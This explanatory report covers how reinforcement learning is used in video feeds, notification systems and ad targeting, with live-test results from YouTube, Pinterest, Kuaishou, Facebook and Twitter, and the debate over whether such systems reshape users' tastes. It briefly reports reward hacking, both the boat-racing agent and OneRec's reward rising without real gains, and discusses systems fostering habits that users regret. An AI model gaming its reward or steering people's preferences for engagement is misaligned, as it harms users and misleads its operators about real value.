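# Reinforcement learning in online personalisation and targeting: how it influences users and what harm has been shown

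## What is reinforcement learning, and what does it add to online personalisation?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user of an online service. Targeting is the related practice of choosing which message, notification, advert or offer a person receives, and when. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to train software to make these choices. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most total reward over time. On a video platform, the reward might be the minutes a user watches, or a quick return to the app.

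RL for recommendation goes back at least to 1997, the date of the earliest system found in a survey by Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*. It became practical for large catalogues once researchers combined it with deep neural networks (deep RL). Even so, *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which describes an RL system at Pinterest, reports that web-scale recommenders still mostly predict a user's immediate response. RL can also count what the user does afterwards, with the next video, during the rest of the session and perhaps on visits the next week. That may serve people better, since the system loses reward if a run of clickbait drives them away. It also raises the worry that a system could get more reward by changing its users' tastes or habits than by serving the ones they already have.

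### How a feed is built

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides the making of a feed into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. It then runs a rough search that takes little compute to find plausible candidates in a pool that can contain billions of items. Next, it scores each candidate and ranks them by score. Finally, it reorders the list for secondary reasons, such as keeping one account from filling the screen.

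Most of the personalisation happens in the scoring. For each user and item, a model predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a finished video counts 1 point and a share counts 5. A cookery clip with a 40 per cent chance of being watched to the end and a 1 per cent chance of being shared scores 0.45. An angry political clip with chances of 30 and 5 per cent scores 0.55, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to finish it. The people who set the weights therefore decide much of what users see.

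The "For You" feed on the social network X is a current example. X released the feed's code after Elon Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish it within a week, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The notes that accompany the code, xAI's *X algorithm*, describe one component that gathers posts from accounts the user follows, another that searches the rest of the network, and a single large model that predicts engagement with each post. The final score is a weighted combination of those predictions, and this method does not require RL.

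Targeted advertising works similarly, but with an auction. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert committee that advised the government, described the process in *Online targeting* (2020). When someone opens a web page, an instant auction offers the advertising space to many bidders, who decide how much that visitor is worth to them. On a platform, an advertiser can supply a list of customers and ask for "lookalikes", for instance the 1 per cent of Facebook users who most resemble them. Advertisers also test versions of a message on different audiences and use the results to adjust their campaigns. Notifications pose the same prediction problem, with the added option of sending nothing for now.

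Some writers reserve the word "targeting" for an advertiser or campaigner deliberately choosing an audience, and call automated selection "recommending". Whittlestone, Vold and Alexandrova, in *The potential harms of online targeting*, a submission to the Centre, note that the difference matters for regulation. The distinction is hard to maintain once the platform's own software finds people who resemble the chosen audience.

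### Predicting clicks, trying options, planning ahead

Take a video app and one user, Ruth. The app's engineers could train its software in three ways.

The usual approach to personalisation is supervised learning. Engineers use logs of past recommendations and what users did next to train a model that predicts how users will respond. When Ruth opens the app, it shows her the video with the best predicted score. The logs cover only what earlier versions of the system showed, so if the app has never offered Ruth a chess video, the model has little data for predicting how she would respond to one.

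Bandit methods, whose name comes from slot machines, deal with that gap by experimenting. The software mostly shows Ruth what looks best and sometimes tries something uncertain to learn how she reacts. LinUCB, a well-known bandit algorithm, adds a bonus to an item's estimated reward when the estimate is uncertain, so that little-tried items get a chance. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026), a paper on such methods, notes their limitation, which is that a bandit treats each recommendation as a one-step decision. Afsar and colleagues likewise point out that a bandit's actions do not affect the state of its environment. In the mathematics, what the app shows Ruth now does not change her before the next choice.

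Full RL drops that assumption and needs a few more terms. The *state* is what the system currently has on record about Ruth, such as a summary of her interests, the last few videos she was shown and her reactions to them. An *action* is showing her a particular video. The *reward* is a number the system receives afterwards, such as the seconds she watches. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action given the state. After each action, Ruth's state changes, with some probability for each possible new state, and the cycle repeats.

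The last term is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, that shrinks later rewards. The system seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. In the convention of the course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), a reward k steps ahead is worth γᵏ⁻¹ of what it would be worth at once. A reward eleven steps ahead thus keeps about 35 per cent of its value when γ is 0.9 and about 90 per cent when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the system is *myopic*. The discount factor is the usual way to set the *horizon*, or how far into the future the rewards that count can reach.

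An invented example shows what difference this makes. The app can show Ruth a shocking clip, which she will watch for 60 seconds before closing the app, or the first part of a series, which she will watch for 40 seconds before watching two more parts for 50 seconds each. A myopic system picks the clip because it counts only the immediate 60 or 40 seconds. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the series is worth 40 + 45 + 40.5 = 125.5 seconds, and the system picks the series whenever γ is above about 0.31. The total is the same whether Ruth keeps watching because she enjoys the series or because the app has given her a habit she would rather not have.

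The system has to estimate those later rewards. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate available in the new state. Over many sessions, these updates carry a late reward back into the estimate for the early choice that led to it. Ben Ayed and colleagues took Pinterest's existing response predictor, kept its network design except for the output, and retrained it to estimate cumulative reward. Exploring on real people can spoil their experience, so the team trained the system on simulated users first. Its horizon was one session, which ended when the user left.

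A company can also optimise for long-run effects without RL. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by engagement* that platforms rank by engagement because their experiments show that users with engagement-ranked feeds return at substantially higher rates than users with chronological ones. The model may optimise only for the next click, but the people who tune and test it keep whichever version brings users back. This cycle of retraining, tuning and live testing also selects for long-run effects, but more slowly than RL and with people making the decisions.

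### Where the concern comes from

Public debate about online influence began with targeting in general. In February 2020, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a review of online targeting that covered people's autonomy and vulnerability, democracy and society, and discrimination. It listed many alleged harms, including compulsive use, political polarisation and gambling adverts reaching children. In one of the experiments it cited, people were 40 per cent more likely to click on adverts matched to personality traits inferred from their Facebook data, and 50 per cent more likely to buy.

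The committee found little empirical evidence, beyond anecdote, of how much harm targeting caused. It blamed this largely on the platforms, which held most of the relevant data. It called for a regulator with a code of practice and powers to demand information, including the power to make platforms give independent researchers secure access to data, but it proposed no specific restrictions on targeting. In its polling, 61 per cent of people favoured regulatory oversight and 17 per cent favoured self-regulation, though most participants in its discussions wanted to keep the convenience that targeting brings.

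Whittlestone, Vold and Alexandrova sorted the harms by the strength of the evidence. They found concrete evidence of discrimination and threats to privacy. They found strong theoretical arguments but weak empirical evidence that targeting undermines autonomy, and added that it was unclear, and somewhat controversial, what would count as evidence of lost autonomy. Most research on influence faces the same difficulty, because a person whose tastes have changed may be content with the new ones.

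The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a bolder claim in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that a social media algorithm designed to maximise clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than simply to learn what each user likes, since a predictable user is easier to supply with things to click on. In Russell's account, people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, which New Statesman (2021) reviewed.

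The claim combines what a learning system could in principle gain by changing people with what social media had already done to them. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that such a gain was possible but doubted that social media had already changed people in this way. It argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that with the algorithms of the day any gain would be lost in noise and outweighed by the gain from showing people what they already like, which is far easier to get. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may also lead to many later clicks, but it does so by giving them information, without changing their underlying wants. One reply noted that Facebook had experimented with deep RL for notifications.

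Russell's version has two further problems. Predictability alone does not produce clicks, since a user who never clicks is entirely predictable. And a model that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for making later clicks more likely, so the mechanism needs either a longer horizon or an outer loop that has the same effect. Russell described click-maximisers in general, but the argument fits RL best.

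Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) took up that narrower case in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that deep RL could change "the nature and potential harms of online influence", and they repeated Russell's claim as an illustration. Much of their concern was with the reward. Designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, and a system will then find the easiest way to score. For example, an RL agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Even a reward that captures exactly what the company intended may harm others. Engagement rises when people find more that they enjoy or when they meet provocative and divisive material, and a company cannot tell which from the engagement figure alone. Whittlestone and her colleagues doubted that any reward function could maximise a company's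 long-term returns while guaranteeing no harm to users' welfare.

They also expected deep RL to increase demand for data, because it needs a great deal and a system that keeps learning after release needs a constant supply. This gives companies a reason to collect or infer ever more sensitive facts about each user. They warned that the same methods could be misused to learn which messages are most persuasive to which individuals, making manipulation and disinformation more effective. They suggested that regulators find ways to require disclosure of where recommender systems use deep RL.

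All this was a forecast, based on how RL works and what companies want rather than on measurements of harm from RL recommenders in use. The authors wrote that deep RL was "not yet seeing widespread deployment", and they named Facebook's notifications as one of a handful of early uses. The obstacles they listed included the delay between a recommendation and the user's response, which can last days or weeks. Platforms have since run RL on live feeds, which supports the forecast about deployment, but the forecast about harm has not yet been shown to hold up as well.

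### Simulated users, ranked feeds and RL systems

Three kinds of evidence bear on these worries, and people often cite one as though it were another.

Simulation is the cheapest way to study what an RL policy learns to do. Researchers write or train a model of a user, then train the policy on it. The result depends heavily on how the simulated user changes. In Pinterest's simulator, the summary of a person's interests stays fixed for the whole session and only the list of recent videos and reactions changes, so the policy has no lasting change of taste to exploit. If researchers make the simulated user's tastes drift, the policy can learn to steer them. These experiments can show that a policy would find a strategy if people worked like the model, but not that people do work that way. Tests on old logs have a related weakness, because the logs don't show how users would have reacted to recommendations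 they never received.

Experiments on engagement-ranked feeds involve real people and real platforms. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Pandey and Milli, describes a randomised, pre-registered study of whether Twitter's engagement ranking amplifies divisive posts, and whether the focus on engagement is the reason. Such studies can show how engagement ranking affects what people see and how they feel about it. But they test the ranking regardless of how it was trained, so any harm they find may be unrelated to long horizons, and an RL system on the same platform might do better or worse. Moehring and colleagues add that outside researchers struggle to get data, can seldom try alternative designs in realistic settings and face legal risks.

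To isolate the effect of RL, researchers would randomly assign users of the same service to an RL policy or a myopic one, then measure their tastes, beliefs or well-being as well as their activity. Companies already do the random assignment. In Pinterest's live A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on real users, the RL policy raised the number of videos watched for more than 10 seconds by 15.81 per cent over the existing supervised system. Ben Ayed and colleagues describe the result as greater "in-session user satisfaction", but they measured viewing.

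## How do video and social feeds use reinforcement learning today?

Most of what outsiders know about reinforcement learning in feeds comes from papers by the companies' own engineers. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) found that working applications are rare outside games, robotics and language models, and that few are adequately documented. Video feeds are among the better documented. Engineers at Google, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou have described their systems and published results from live A/B tests.

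These systems are all called RL, but they look ahead by very different amounts. One YouTube recommender counted what people watched over the next few hours. One at Kuaishou measures how soon people come back, over many visits, while Kuaishou's newest scores each video separately. The difference matters because Russell's argument depends on either a long horizon or an outer loop.

### YouTube: learning from other systems' logs

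*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described an RL system that Google ran on YouTube. The system chose from a catalogue of millions of videos. According to Rawat, it was one of several programs that nominated videos, and a separate model then scored the pooled nominations and built the page.

The system summarises each user as a list of numbers, which a neural network updates after every video. Each video also has a list of numbers. The more closely a video's list matches the user's, the higher the probability the policy gives to that video. The probabilities over the whole catalogue add up to 1.

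To improve those probabilities the engineers used REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, without first estimating the value of each action as Q-learning does. For every recommendation in the logs, it adds up the rewards that followed, such as clicks and minutes watched, and shrinks the later ones by the discount factor. It then changes the network so that the same recommendation becomes more likely, in proportion to the total:

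change in the network ∝ R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to video a for a user in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the network's settings to raise that probability, and R is the discounted total of rewards. Rawat gives a window of 4 to 10 hours for these rewards. If Ruth watches a chess video for 5 minutes at noon and then watches 40 minutes of other things that afternoon, the chess video is credited with nearly 45 minutes when there is little discounting. A video that she watches for 8 minutes before closing the app for the day is credited with 8 minutes.

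The formula is right only if the logged recommendations came from the same policy that the engineers are training. At YouTube they came from a mixture of older and parallel recommenders, and the logs arrived every several hours. If those recommenders showed people like Ruth a cookery clip 90 times and a chess video 10 times, the cookery clip gets nine times as many upward pushes, even if people like the two equally. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each push by an *importance weight*, which is the new policy's probability of showing the video divided by the old mixture's. If the new policy gives each video a 50 per cent chance, a cookery push has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a chess push has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 cookery pushes and the 10 chess pushes then have equal totals. The engineers could not record the old systems' probabilities, so a second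 part of the network estimates them from the logs.

Weights become very large for videos that the old systems almost never showed, so a few unusual sessions can have too much influence on the training. The team capped the weights at e³, about 20. When it raised the cap to e⁵, about 150, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent.

An exact correction would also multiply by a ratio for every later choice in Ruth's afternoon. Chen and colleagues left those ratios out because their product would be too erratic, and accepted a slight bias in return. The credit for the chess video therefore reflects what the older recommenders showed Ruth afterwards. In any one round of training, the policy can learn which video is a good start to an afternoon of the older recommenders' choices, but little about how well its own follow-ups would do. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with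 Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the same method and keeps the ratios for several choices in a row.

YouTube shows several videos at a time, and the system nominated 16. A policy trained to pick the single best video tends to put nearly all its probability on that one, which makes it a poor guide to the other 15 places. The team therefore trained for the chance that a video appears anywhere in the list. If the system draws K videos independently and drops duplicates, that chance is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ, where π is the video's probability on a single draw. With K at 16, a video needs a probability of only about 4 per cent to have an even chance of making the list. This change multiplies each training update by an extra factor, K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, which is about 14 for a video at 1 per cent and about 0.6 for one at 20 per cent. Most of the training thus goes to plausible videos that seldom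 appear.

Both corrections worked in small simulations. In one, ten items had rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. An uncorrected learner settled on items in the middle, while the corrected one found the best. On the live site, the importance weights nearly tripled nominations of videos outside the historically top ranks, and people viewed 0.53 per cent more videos, though watch time did not change significantly. The top-K correction then raised watch time by 0.85 per cent and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent. The team also let a partly random policy serve a small share of traffic, and training on the resulting data raised watch time by 0.07 per cent.

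Chen and colleagues present these gains as improvements in users' "long term satisfaction". Rawat points out that none of the tests varied the discount factor, and that the simulated users had no state that could change. The 0.85 per cent gain came from building better lists out of biased logs. It is not evidence that counting 4 to 10 hours of later watching helped, and it does not show whether the policy changed anyone's tastes.

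### Two tests of the horizon itself

A second Google team (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing that question in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. They wanted to estimate the long-run value of recommendations on YouTube's homepage, where people see a list, or *slate*, of items at once. An RL system that treats every possible list as a separate action soon has too many actions to learn about. Just 20 items make 1,140 possible lists of three, and YouTube had on the order of 100 million items.

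Their method, SlateQ, rests on two assumptions. A user picks at most one video from a list, and the videos they pass over have no effect on what they do later. The long-run value of a list A is then the sum of its videos' long-run values, each weighted by the chance that the user picks it:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i)

If Ruth has a 0.6 chance of picking a cookery clip, which leads to 10 minutes of watching in the long run, and a 0.3 chance of picking the first part of a series, which leads to 40 minutes, the list is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 18 minutes. This counts the times she picks neither as zero. YouTube already had a model that predicted clicks, so the engineers could take the probabilities from it and train only the long-run values.

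Ie and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users. Random recommendations earned an average return of 159.2 per session, those chosen only for their immediate reward earned 166.3, and the best long-run version earned 174.6. The long-run versions also recommended higher-quality items, because high quality lengthened sessions in the simulator. This benefited the simulated users, but the result depends on the designers' choice to link quality to session length.

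In the live test, a small fraction of YouTube's users saw a homepage that ranked videos by predicted long-run engagement instead of predicted immediate engagement. The network's design, inputs and other predictions stayed the same. The model was trained with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of what the current system does. The system then ranks by those estimates, so each round of training improves the policy by one step. The reward covered visits over N days, but the paper does not give a value for N. Homepage visits come at irregular intervals, so the discount depended on the time between them. A visit at time t₂ after one at time t₁ was weighted by γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c), where c sets the time scale.

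Over three weeks, users who got the long-run ranking spent significantly more time engaged than the control group. Ie and colleagues show the increase in a chart but don't give the number in the text. Still, the two groups differed in so little else that this is better evidence that a longer horizon raises use than the REINFORCE tests are.

Pinterest's live test of RecoMind offers a similar comparison over a much shorter horizon. Ben Ayed and colleagues rewarded their Q-learning policy with the predicted probability that a user would save each video, and the control system ranked videos by the same prediction. The main difference was therefore that the policy also counted later saves. It discounted them by a factor of 0.75 per video, so a save five videos ahead kept about 24 per cent of its value and one ten videos ahead kept about 6 per cent.

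Among 40 million users, the policy raised saves by 3.69 per cent and the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent, in addition to the large rise in longer views. Watching grew more than saving even though the reward counted only saves, possibly because the policy was rewarded for total saves over a session. Each further video gave another chance of a save, and the simulated session ended when the model predicted that the user would leave, so the policy scored higher by keeping people in the session. Any system that adds up positive rewards until the user leaves has the same incentive, whatever the designers choose to reward.

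The simulator forecast the rise in saves fairly well, at 4.8 per cent, but it forecast a rise of only 2.9 per cent in videos watched, a third of the actual increase. Real people stayed longer than the simulated ones. Pinterest's gains look much larger than those of the other companies, perhaps partly because the control ranked by saves alone, a narrower target than the mix of predictions that feeds commonly use. Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in their measures of diversity and fairness. Their published results cover behaviour within a session, so they do not show whether people came back more often.

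### Kuaishou: rewarding a quick return

It is harder to train a recommender to bring people back to the app than to keep them watching, because a return happens hours or days later and nobody can tell which video in a session prompted it. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, a system at Kuaishou that is trained to increase these returns.

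Kuaishou's feed, like others, ranks each video by a weighted sum of predicted responses, and RLUR chooses the weights. Each time a user's app requests more videos, RLUR sets eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each predicted response, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. The app then shows the six videos with the highest totals. Platform staff would otherwise set such weights for everyone or for large groups, but RLUR can vary them by user and by request.

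The policy's main objective is to shorten the gaps between visits, so training favours weights that do this. If Ruth closes the app at nine in the evening and opens it again at seven the next morning, the system records a ten-hour gap. The discount factor is 0.95 per visit, with no discounting within a visit, so a gap 13 visits ahead counts about half as much as the present one. For somebody who opens the app four times a day, 13 visits take a little over three days.

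Return times are noisy. Public events can bring people back or keep them away, so Cai and colleagues' system, RLUR, divides each gap between visits by a prediction of how long it would be. Very active users return quickly whatever they see and could dominate the training, so the team trained separate policies for high-activity and low-activity users. Because the return comes so late, the policy also receives immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, plus a bonus for showing videos to users with unfamiliar histories. RLUR is therefore partly an ordinary engagement system, and it weights the immediate and return rewards equally.

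In the live test, Kuaishou randomly assigned users to RLUR or the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that tries many settings of the weights, keeps the ones that score best and searches again near them. RLUR's lead grew for about 100 days. By then its users opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2 per cent higher. Next-day retention was 0.053 per cent higher and seventh-day retention was 0.063 per cent higher. Kuaishou then launched RLUR across the app.

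The control method in this test is an automated form of the outer loop, which tunes the feed's weights without RL. Unlike the control, RLUR chooses weights for each request and passes credit from later visits back to earlier ones. It is unclear how much passing credit back contributes, because the two methods differ in many ways and the team tested a shorter horizon only in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, with a stripped-down version of the system. When that version ignored all visits after the next one, simulated users came back after 2.001 days on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, they came back after 1.961 days, 2 per cent sooner.

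Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of user satisfaction but, as with Ruth's series, the system would earn the same reward if the person kept returning out of a habit they regret.

### OneRec: reinforcement learning on one video at a time

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a different kind of recommender that Kuaishou has since built. A usual feed searches for candidate videos, scores them and reorders them in separate stages, while OneRec uses a single model that works much like a language model. Each video has a code of three symbols, running from coarse to fine, so that similar videos have similar codes. The model takes a user's history as input and generates the code of a video to show next. Kuaishou's team reports that OneRec costs about a tenth as much to run as the older multi-stage system.

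The first phase of training teaches the model to predict which videos people went on to watch. That alone would tie it to the choices of the old recommender, so the team added RL. The model generates 512 videos for each user in a sample, and a second model, the *reward model*, estimates how well each video suits the user. Kuaishou trained the reward model on users' clicks, likes, comments, viewing and other responses. Training then makes the first model more likely to generate videos that score above the group's average and less likely to generate those that score below it. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO, which developers of language models use.

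This is RL, but the reward for a video depends only on that video and not on anything Ruth does later that evening or the next day, so OneRec in effect solves a one-step bandit problem. Russell's mechanism barely applies to such a system. If OneRec shifts its users' tastes, it does so as a side effect or through the outer loop.

RL also accounts for only part of OneRec's headline gains. Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5 per cent of the traffic to its main feed and to Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. The two feeds together have 400 million daily users. OneRec with RL roughly matched the old system, adding 0.01 per cent to the time people spent in the main app and 0.06 per cent in Lite. When the reward model also picked the best of the generated videos before they were shown, the gains rose to 0.54 and 1.24 per cent. Seven-day lifetime, a measure of retention over a week, rose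 by 0.05 and 0.08 per cent. In a separate comparison of OneRec with and without RL, RL added 0.26 per cent to app time on the main feed and 0.22 per cent on Lite.

The effect of RL depended heavily on the choice of reward. In one set of experiments, the team rewarded OneRec only for the predicted chance that a user would view the video. After RL, people watched fewer videos for longer. The model's lead over the old system in watch time rose from 4.61 to 5.73 per cent, while its deficit in the number of videos viewed grew from 12.75 to 15.49 per cent. With the broader score from the reward model, RL raised both watch time and the number of videos viewed. In another experiment, a change to the training raised the predicted reward by 5.61 per cent but app time by only 0.04 per cent. The team attributed this to slight *reward hacking*, the term for what the boat-racing agent did when it circled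 for points.

OneRec also began to favour content farms, accounts that mass-produce recycled and clipped videos of uneven quality. The team then cut the reward for such videos whenever their share of recommendations passed a set limit. Their exposure fell by 9.59 per cent, while watch time and app time held steady. A platform can evidently use the reward to reduce the exposure of unwanted content it can identify, with little effect on use.

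Reward hacking was one reason for the next version, which replaced the reward model's score with a reward based on what users did (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). The system compares how long a user watched a video with how long the same user watched other videos of similar length, so that long videos gain no advantage from their length. The top quarter of videos on this measure count as +1, a video the user marks as "dislike" counts as −1, and the rest count as 0.

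By then OneRec was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so the team could train the new version on people's reactions to OneRec's own recommendations. This meant that the system learned from behaviour its own choices had shaped. When the team trained it only on videos that the older system had recommended, app time on the main feed rose by 0.165 per cent over the first OneRec, but comments fell by 4.98 per cent. When the team added OneRec's own recommendations, app time rose by 0.227 per cent and comments by 6.39 per cent.

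The team also compared this reward with the old one, using the new model for both. Training on the reward model's scores increased comments on the main feed by 15.5 per cent over the first OneRec, against 0.9 per cent for the reward based on watching. The watching reward increased app time slightly more, by 0.299 per cent against 0.269 per cent. Both tests also changed the model's architecture, so the gains over the first OneRec cannot be attributed to RL alone, but the difference between the two shows how the choice of reward affects what people do more of.

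In the main test, with a larger model, OneRec-V2 raised app time by 0.467 per cent on the main feed and 0.741 per cent on Lite, compared with the first OneRec. Seven-day lifetime rose by 0.069 and 0.034 per cent. A further test sent every request from 1 per cent of users to OneRec-V2. Comments on the main feed rose by 29 per cent, but views of new videos that had yet to find an audience fell by 44.7 per cent on the main feed and 36.7 per cent on Lite. The team calls this drop a critical challenge.

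The same report acknowledges that OneRec-V2 has a short horizon and does not optimise long-term value directly. The team relies on its own rule of thumb that relatively long viewing now goes with long-term value. It plans to work towards a model that optimises long-term value directly, so a later version may look more like RLUR.

### Horizons and effect sizes

Each company in the table compared its system with a different control, so a larger percentage does not mean a better or more powerful system.

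| System | What the reward counts | Horizon | Live result and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE on YouTube, Chen and colleagues | Clicks and watch time | 4 to 10 hours | Watch time +0.85%, from the top-K correction, against the previous RL version |
| SlateQ on YouTube's homepage, Ie and colleagues | Engagement | Repeated visits, up to an unstated number of days | More engagement time, shown only in a chart, against a myopic ranker |
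| RecoMind at Pinterest, Ben Ayed and colleagues | Predicted saves | One session, discount 0.75 per video | Videos watched +8.85%, saves +3.69%, against ranking by the immediate chance of a save |
| RLUR at Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Time until the next visit, plus immediate engagement | Many visits, discount 0.95 per visit | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2%, against a search for the best weights |
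| OneRec at Kuaishou, *OneRec Technical Report* | A learned score for each video | One video | App time +0.54% and +1.24%, seven-day lifetime +0.05% and +0.08%, against the old system; includes selection by the reward model |
| OneRec-V2 at Kuaishou, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Relative viewing time and dislikes | One video | App time +0.467% and +0.741%, seven-day lifetime +0.069% and +0.034%, against OneRec; includes a new architecture |

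Most of the gains are fractions of a per cent. Kuaishou's engineers regard a change of 0.1 per cent in app time or 0.01 per cent in seven-day lifetime as statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance in tests of that size. If the average user spends an hour a day in the app, a gain of 0.5 per cent adds 18 seconds per person, or 2 million hours a day across 400 million daily users. A rise of 0.2 per cent in daily users would mean 800,000 more people opening the app each day. Improvements can also build on each other. The main-feed gains of OneRec and OneRec-V2 come to about 1 per cent if they simply add up.

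An average increase of 18 seconds could mean that everyone watched slightly more, or that most people did not change while one user in a hundred watched for an extra half-hour. The second pattern would matter much more to anyone worried about compulsive use, but the averages in these papers cannot distinguish the two. In OneRec's results, app time grew more than ten times as much as seven-day lifetime, which suggests that people mostly stayed longer and that few came back who would otherwise have stayed away.

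None of the live results in the table includes a measure of well-being. The companies counted minutes, visits, saves, likes and comments. Several of the papers describe such counts as satisfaction or enjoyment, although the researchers did not ask users whether they were satisfied. The results also include few signs of displeasure. OneRec-V2 counts dislikes against a video in training, but its published test results do not include the number of dislikes. Pinterest's simulator predicted that users would hide 2.5 per cent fewer videos under RL, but the live test results do not include hidden videos.

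## How is reinforcement learning used to target notifications, adverts and payments?

Teams that run notifications have to take signs of annoyance into account, because an annoyed user can switch the messages off for good. Their systems can also choose to send nothing, which makes notifications a good setting for studying the effects of planning over a longer horizon. Adverts, gifts and discounts raise a further problem, because the reward is often money and some of it comes from the user.

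### Comparing sending with not sending

A system rewarded for opened notifications will always send one if it considers only the immediate reward. If an app alerts Ruth to a chess tournament, there is perhaps a 2 per cent chance that she opens the message, but she cannot open a message the app never sent. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Should I send this notification?*, based on their work at Twitter. The harm comes later, when people start to ignore the messages, block them or delete the app. Companies usually add rules by hand to limit this harm, such as a daily cap.

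Facebook used RL instead for certain types of notification. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Horizon*, describe the company's general platform for RL and this use of it. The older system scored each message much as a feed scores posts and sent it if the score was high enough. That missed effects that appear long after the decision, and it could not tell how much difference the message made. The new policy uses Q-learning with a neural network. For each candidate message, it estimates the long-run value of sending and the long-run value of dropping, and it sends if

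σ(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Ruth opens Facebook every evening anyway, so that sending is worth 6.1 and dropping 6.0. The formula gives 0.52. For a lapsed user, sending might be worth 1.8 and dropping 1.0, which gives 0.69. With a threshold of 0.6, only the lapsed user gets a message, even if Ruth is more likely to click.

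The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Ruth's annoyance is therefore reflected only in that penalty, which the engineers set, and in any activity that Facebook later loses. A controller also adjusts the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's, so a longer horizon could do little to reduce the number sent. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions but give no figures. The gain was about zero at first and grew as the model retrained each day on people's reactions to its decisions.

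### Why Twitter's policy held messages back

O'Brien and colleagues built their policy on the user's *streak*, the number of notifications in a row that the person has opened or ignored. After three opens Ruth's streak is +3, and one ignored message resets it to −1. In Twitter's logs, people on opening streaks opened more than their own average, and people on ignoring streaks opened less. Each open earns a reward of 1. If p is the chance that Ruth opens a message and V is the best long-run value available from a given streak, then

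Q(send) = p × [1 + γV(after an open)] + (1 − p) × γV(after an ignored message)

Q(drop) = γV(streak unchanged)

Sending Ruth a message she will probably ignore makes her less likely to open later ones, so the policy sends one only when p exceeds a cutoff. The team calculated this cutoff in advance for each type of user and each streak.

The team could not tell from the logs whether ignored messages cause people to ignore more, because someone who opens notifications only at weekends would produce the same pattern. They therefore assumed that a fraction of the correlation, κ, was causal, and tried several values of κ on real users for 33 days. Setting κ to 0 assumes that messages have no effect on later behaviour, in which case the best policy is to send everything. The table compares some of the results with Twitter's existing rule, which sent a message if its predicted chance of being opened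 was high enough.

| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, daily cap raised by 2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| RL, κ = 0.2, daily cap raised by 2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| RL, κ = 0.4, daily cap unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| RL, κ = 0.6, daily cap raised by 1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

The best RL version interrupted people less than the existing rule and brought slightly more of them to Twitter each day. Compared with the myopic policy under the same cap, it sent about a quarter fewer notifications but had about 0.3 per cent fewer daily users. Planning over a longer horizon can therefore make notifications less intrusive, contrary to what critics of long-horizon systems tend to expect.

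However, the policy that sent everything had the most daily users. The share of people who kept notifications switched on did not change significantly in any group, so the predicted damage from over-sending did not appear within 33 days. A company judging these policies by a month of daily user numbers would have picked the one that bothered people most.

Twitter's policy also holds back weak messages to keep users in the habit of opening the rest. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as users learning to trust Twitter to send relevant content, and they acknowledge that opening a notification does not guarantee that the user got any value from it. A record of opens also doesn't distinguish users who trust the messages from users who check their phones compulsively.

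LinkedIn queues messages that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary, and every few hours a policy decides whether to send each user the top one in their queue. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, trained the policy on a week of logs in which some decisions were random, and rewarded it for each visit to the site before the next decision. The control was a model that compared the chance of a visit with and without the message and needed one to three weeks of live tuning after each change.

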